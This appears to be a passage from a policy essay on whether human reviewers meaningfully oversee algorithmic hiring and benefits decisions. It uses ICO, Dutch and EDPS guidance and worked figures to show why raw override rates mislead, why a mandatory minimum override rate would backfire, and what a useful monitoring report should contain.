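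The ICO's March 2026 findings on recruitment are a reason to doubt those labels. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

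In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's score and answers, and was trained to review all the scores. But the manager focuses on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each one.

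An overall override rate could easily hide a difference in how a manager treats favorable and unfavorable ratings. If a tool rates 300 of 1,000 applicants green and 700 red, a manager might read the green applications carefully, turn down 90 of them, and reject all the red ones. The override rate would be 9 percent, which looks like evidence of an attentive manager, but it would be 30 percent for green candidates and zero for red ones. Another manager might override 27 green ratings and 63 red ones and have the same overall rate.

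Splitting the override rate by recommendation would show the difference, but a rate of zero for red candidates doesn't prove that nobody considered them, since they might all lack a licence that the job requires. The ICO's conclusion about the manager depends on how the manager worked, which the rate alone would not have shown.

Respondents to the Dutch consultation described a related problem they called "selective automation bias", in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people but relies on human insight for another (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). An auditor should therefore compare override rates between groups of people, such as those of different nationalities or ages, as well as between recommendations.

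Considered deference would probably not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's position. Suppose the hiring manager had checked the tool's record over several years and found, correctly, that red candidates almost never do well in the job. Rejecting them unread might then be a sensible policy. But the ICO says that meaningful involvement must extend to every candidate, and contrasts it with applying an output "without meaningful consideration of whether the automated decision was appropriate". It also says that helping to design or configure the scoring model is not enough, because this happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The same is true of a manager's decision to adopt a policy of following the tool.

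The employer could keep the policy. The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. The second option seems more honest for an employer that doesn't intend to read the red applications.

### A minimum override rate

A regulator could go further and require reviewers to override a minimum share of outputs, such as 5 percent. Compliance would be easy to check, because many organisations already have the logs and an inspector could compare hundreds of offices without opening any case files.

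A very low override rate can also indicate a problem with human review. If an audit finds that a tool is wrong in about 100 of every 1,000 cases, and staff override only one in 1,000, at least 99 errors got through. The staff may have read every file and missed the errors, but the office ought to check whether they did.

This makes a low rate useful as a warning sign, but a binding minimum would do harm. Take a good tool that gets 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations wrong, and four reviewers who have to meet the 5 percent minimum:

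| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions afterwards | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and overrides nothing else | 10 | 0 | No |
| Finds every error, then overrides 40 more to reach the minimum | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Overrides 50 at random | 50 | 59 on average | Yes |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 10 | No |

The perfect reviewer and the one who reads nothing both fail the override-rate test, while both reviewers who pass do more harm than the one who reads nothing. This problem gets worse as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors for a reviewer to find.

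Staff would also choose which outputs to override. Someone short of the minimum at the end of the month might change a few refusals to payments, since applicants don't appeal against being paid. An applicant's chances would then depend partly on when in the month their case was decided.

The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is badly designed and should not go into use until the problem is fixed. By that standard, an agency that met a high minimum override rate by correcting real mistakes would be showing that its software was unfit for use.

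A single minimum also doesn't account for how often a careful person would disagree, and the pension clerk might never meet it. Suppose an agency flags every reviewer whose override rate is below 1 percent. Ten of its 100 reviewers have stopped judging, and nine of those are flagged. So are 27 of the 90 careful reviewers, because their cases are straightforward. Only a quarter of the 36 flagged reviewers have stopped judging. That might be acceptable if flagging leads to a conversation and a look at some files, but the flag would be a terrible basis for discipline.

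Chance also affects override rates in small samples. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of outputs in the long run has about a 36 percent chance of overriding none in a batch of 50.

An expected override rate is easier to defend if it comes from the agency's own cases. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that agencies set aside a random set of cases for people to decide manually. This "prospective benchmarking" is meant to test the algorithm's outputs, but the same cases would also show how often staff disagree with the algorithm when they can't see its answer. If staff disagree in 2 percent of these cases, the agency should expect them to override about 2 percent when they can see the answer, but it would need to explain such a low rate if they disagree in 12 percent.

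### Staff who know that someone is counting

A log of overrides might show that staff use their own judgment, but keeping one can make them override less. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites the Polish job centres, where the log was one of the things that discouraged staff from correcting profiles. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded any change. A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", and said that they would have to explain themselves.

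Requiring a reason for each override, as the ICO toolkit does, could have a similar but milder effect. If reviewers must write a paragraph to reject an output but can accept it with one click, a clerk with 40 claims left late in the day has a reason to accept doubtful outputs. The agency could even out the effort by asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances. This would fit the Dutch authority's view that training should enable reviewers to justify both accepting and rejecting an output.

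A minimum override rate would instead push staff to override more often, and the rate would then mostly reflect what they thought their managers wanted. Any measure that staff believe will affect their careers has this problem.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations can prevent the chilling effect by taking care over how they monitor people and how they explain it. It also says that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake, but that the organisation should still be able to assess the quality of their work. An organisation could combine these aims by giving managers override figures only for whole teams and letting an auditor outside the management line see the figures for individuals. The auditor needs individual figures because one person might make nearly all of a team's overrides, which the team figures would not show.

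Respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation suggested letting reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm. If reviewers could do this without changing the decision, the records would help distinguish clerks who are afraid to act on their view from clerks who never formed one. The Polish override rate could not distinguish these two groups.

### What a monitoring report should contain

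Suppose a benefits agency processes 10,000 claims in three months with software that recommends paying or refusing each one. Its staff override 310 of the recommendations, or 3.1 percent. A useful report would split that figure by recommendation and set it beside two other kinds of evidence. One is a random sample of claims that staff decided without seeing the recommendation, 400 of each kind. The other is a set of planted errors, in which the software recommended paying claims that broke the rules or refusing claims that met them:

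| | Recommended payment | Recommended refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown to staff | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Overridden | 280 (4%) | 30 (1%) |
| Staff disagreed when the recommendation was hidden | 5% | 15% |
| Planted errors rejected | 30 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

If staff never override a recommendation they agree with, conditional reliance is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, for payments and 1 − 1/15, or 0.93, for refusals. With a sample of 400, the figure for payments could be anywhere from 0 to a little over 0.4, while the figure for refusals would stay close to 0.9. So when staff disagree with a recommendation, they seem to keep their own view on most payments but give way on nearly all refusals.

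Perhaps the software points out undeclared income that staff working alone tend to miss, and they check it and agree. But that wouldn't explain why they also accepted 32 of the 40 deliberately wrong refusals, unless those errors were unusually hard to spot. Staff may also be under pressure from managers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Staff given that kind of instruction might accept a refusal they know is wrong.

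To find out whether staff exercised their own judgment, someone would have to read the files and talk to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10 percent, including both positive and negative outcomes. If staff overrode 30 of 3,000 refusals, an audit of overrides alone would miss the 2,970 they accepted.

The report should state what the agency counts as an override, how many recommendations staff approved without opening the file, and how large caseloads were. It should also state whether the software changed during the period, because an update could alter how often staff have reason to disagree. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends tracking complaints and objections. These may reveal mistakes that both the software and the reviewer missed, though many people who are wrongly refused never complain. Under the EDPS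 checklist, more than one person independently reviews each decision with serious effects, and the agency records how often they agree. Reviewers who can see the recommendation may always agree only because they all follow it.

The agency would also have a legal problem if the audit found that staff were approving refusals without considering them. The ICO's reasoning about the red candidates would presumably apply, and those refusals would count as solely automated, though the payments might not. An agency that had published only the 3.1 percent could have kept believing that a person was deciding every claim.

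By the time such a report appears, the agency has already decided thousands of people's claims. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and let agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's harms onto junior staff. He would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt the algorithm. An agency could get most of the figures in the table from a trial on claims it had already settled.
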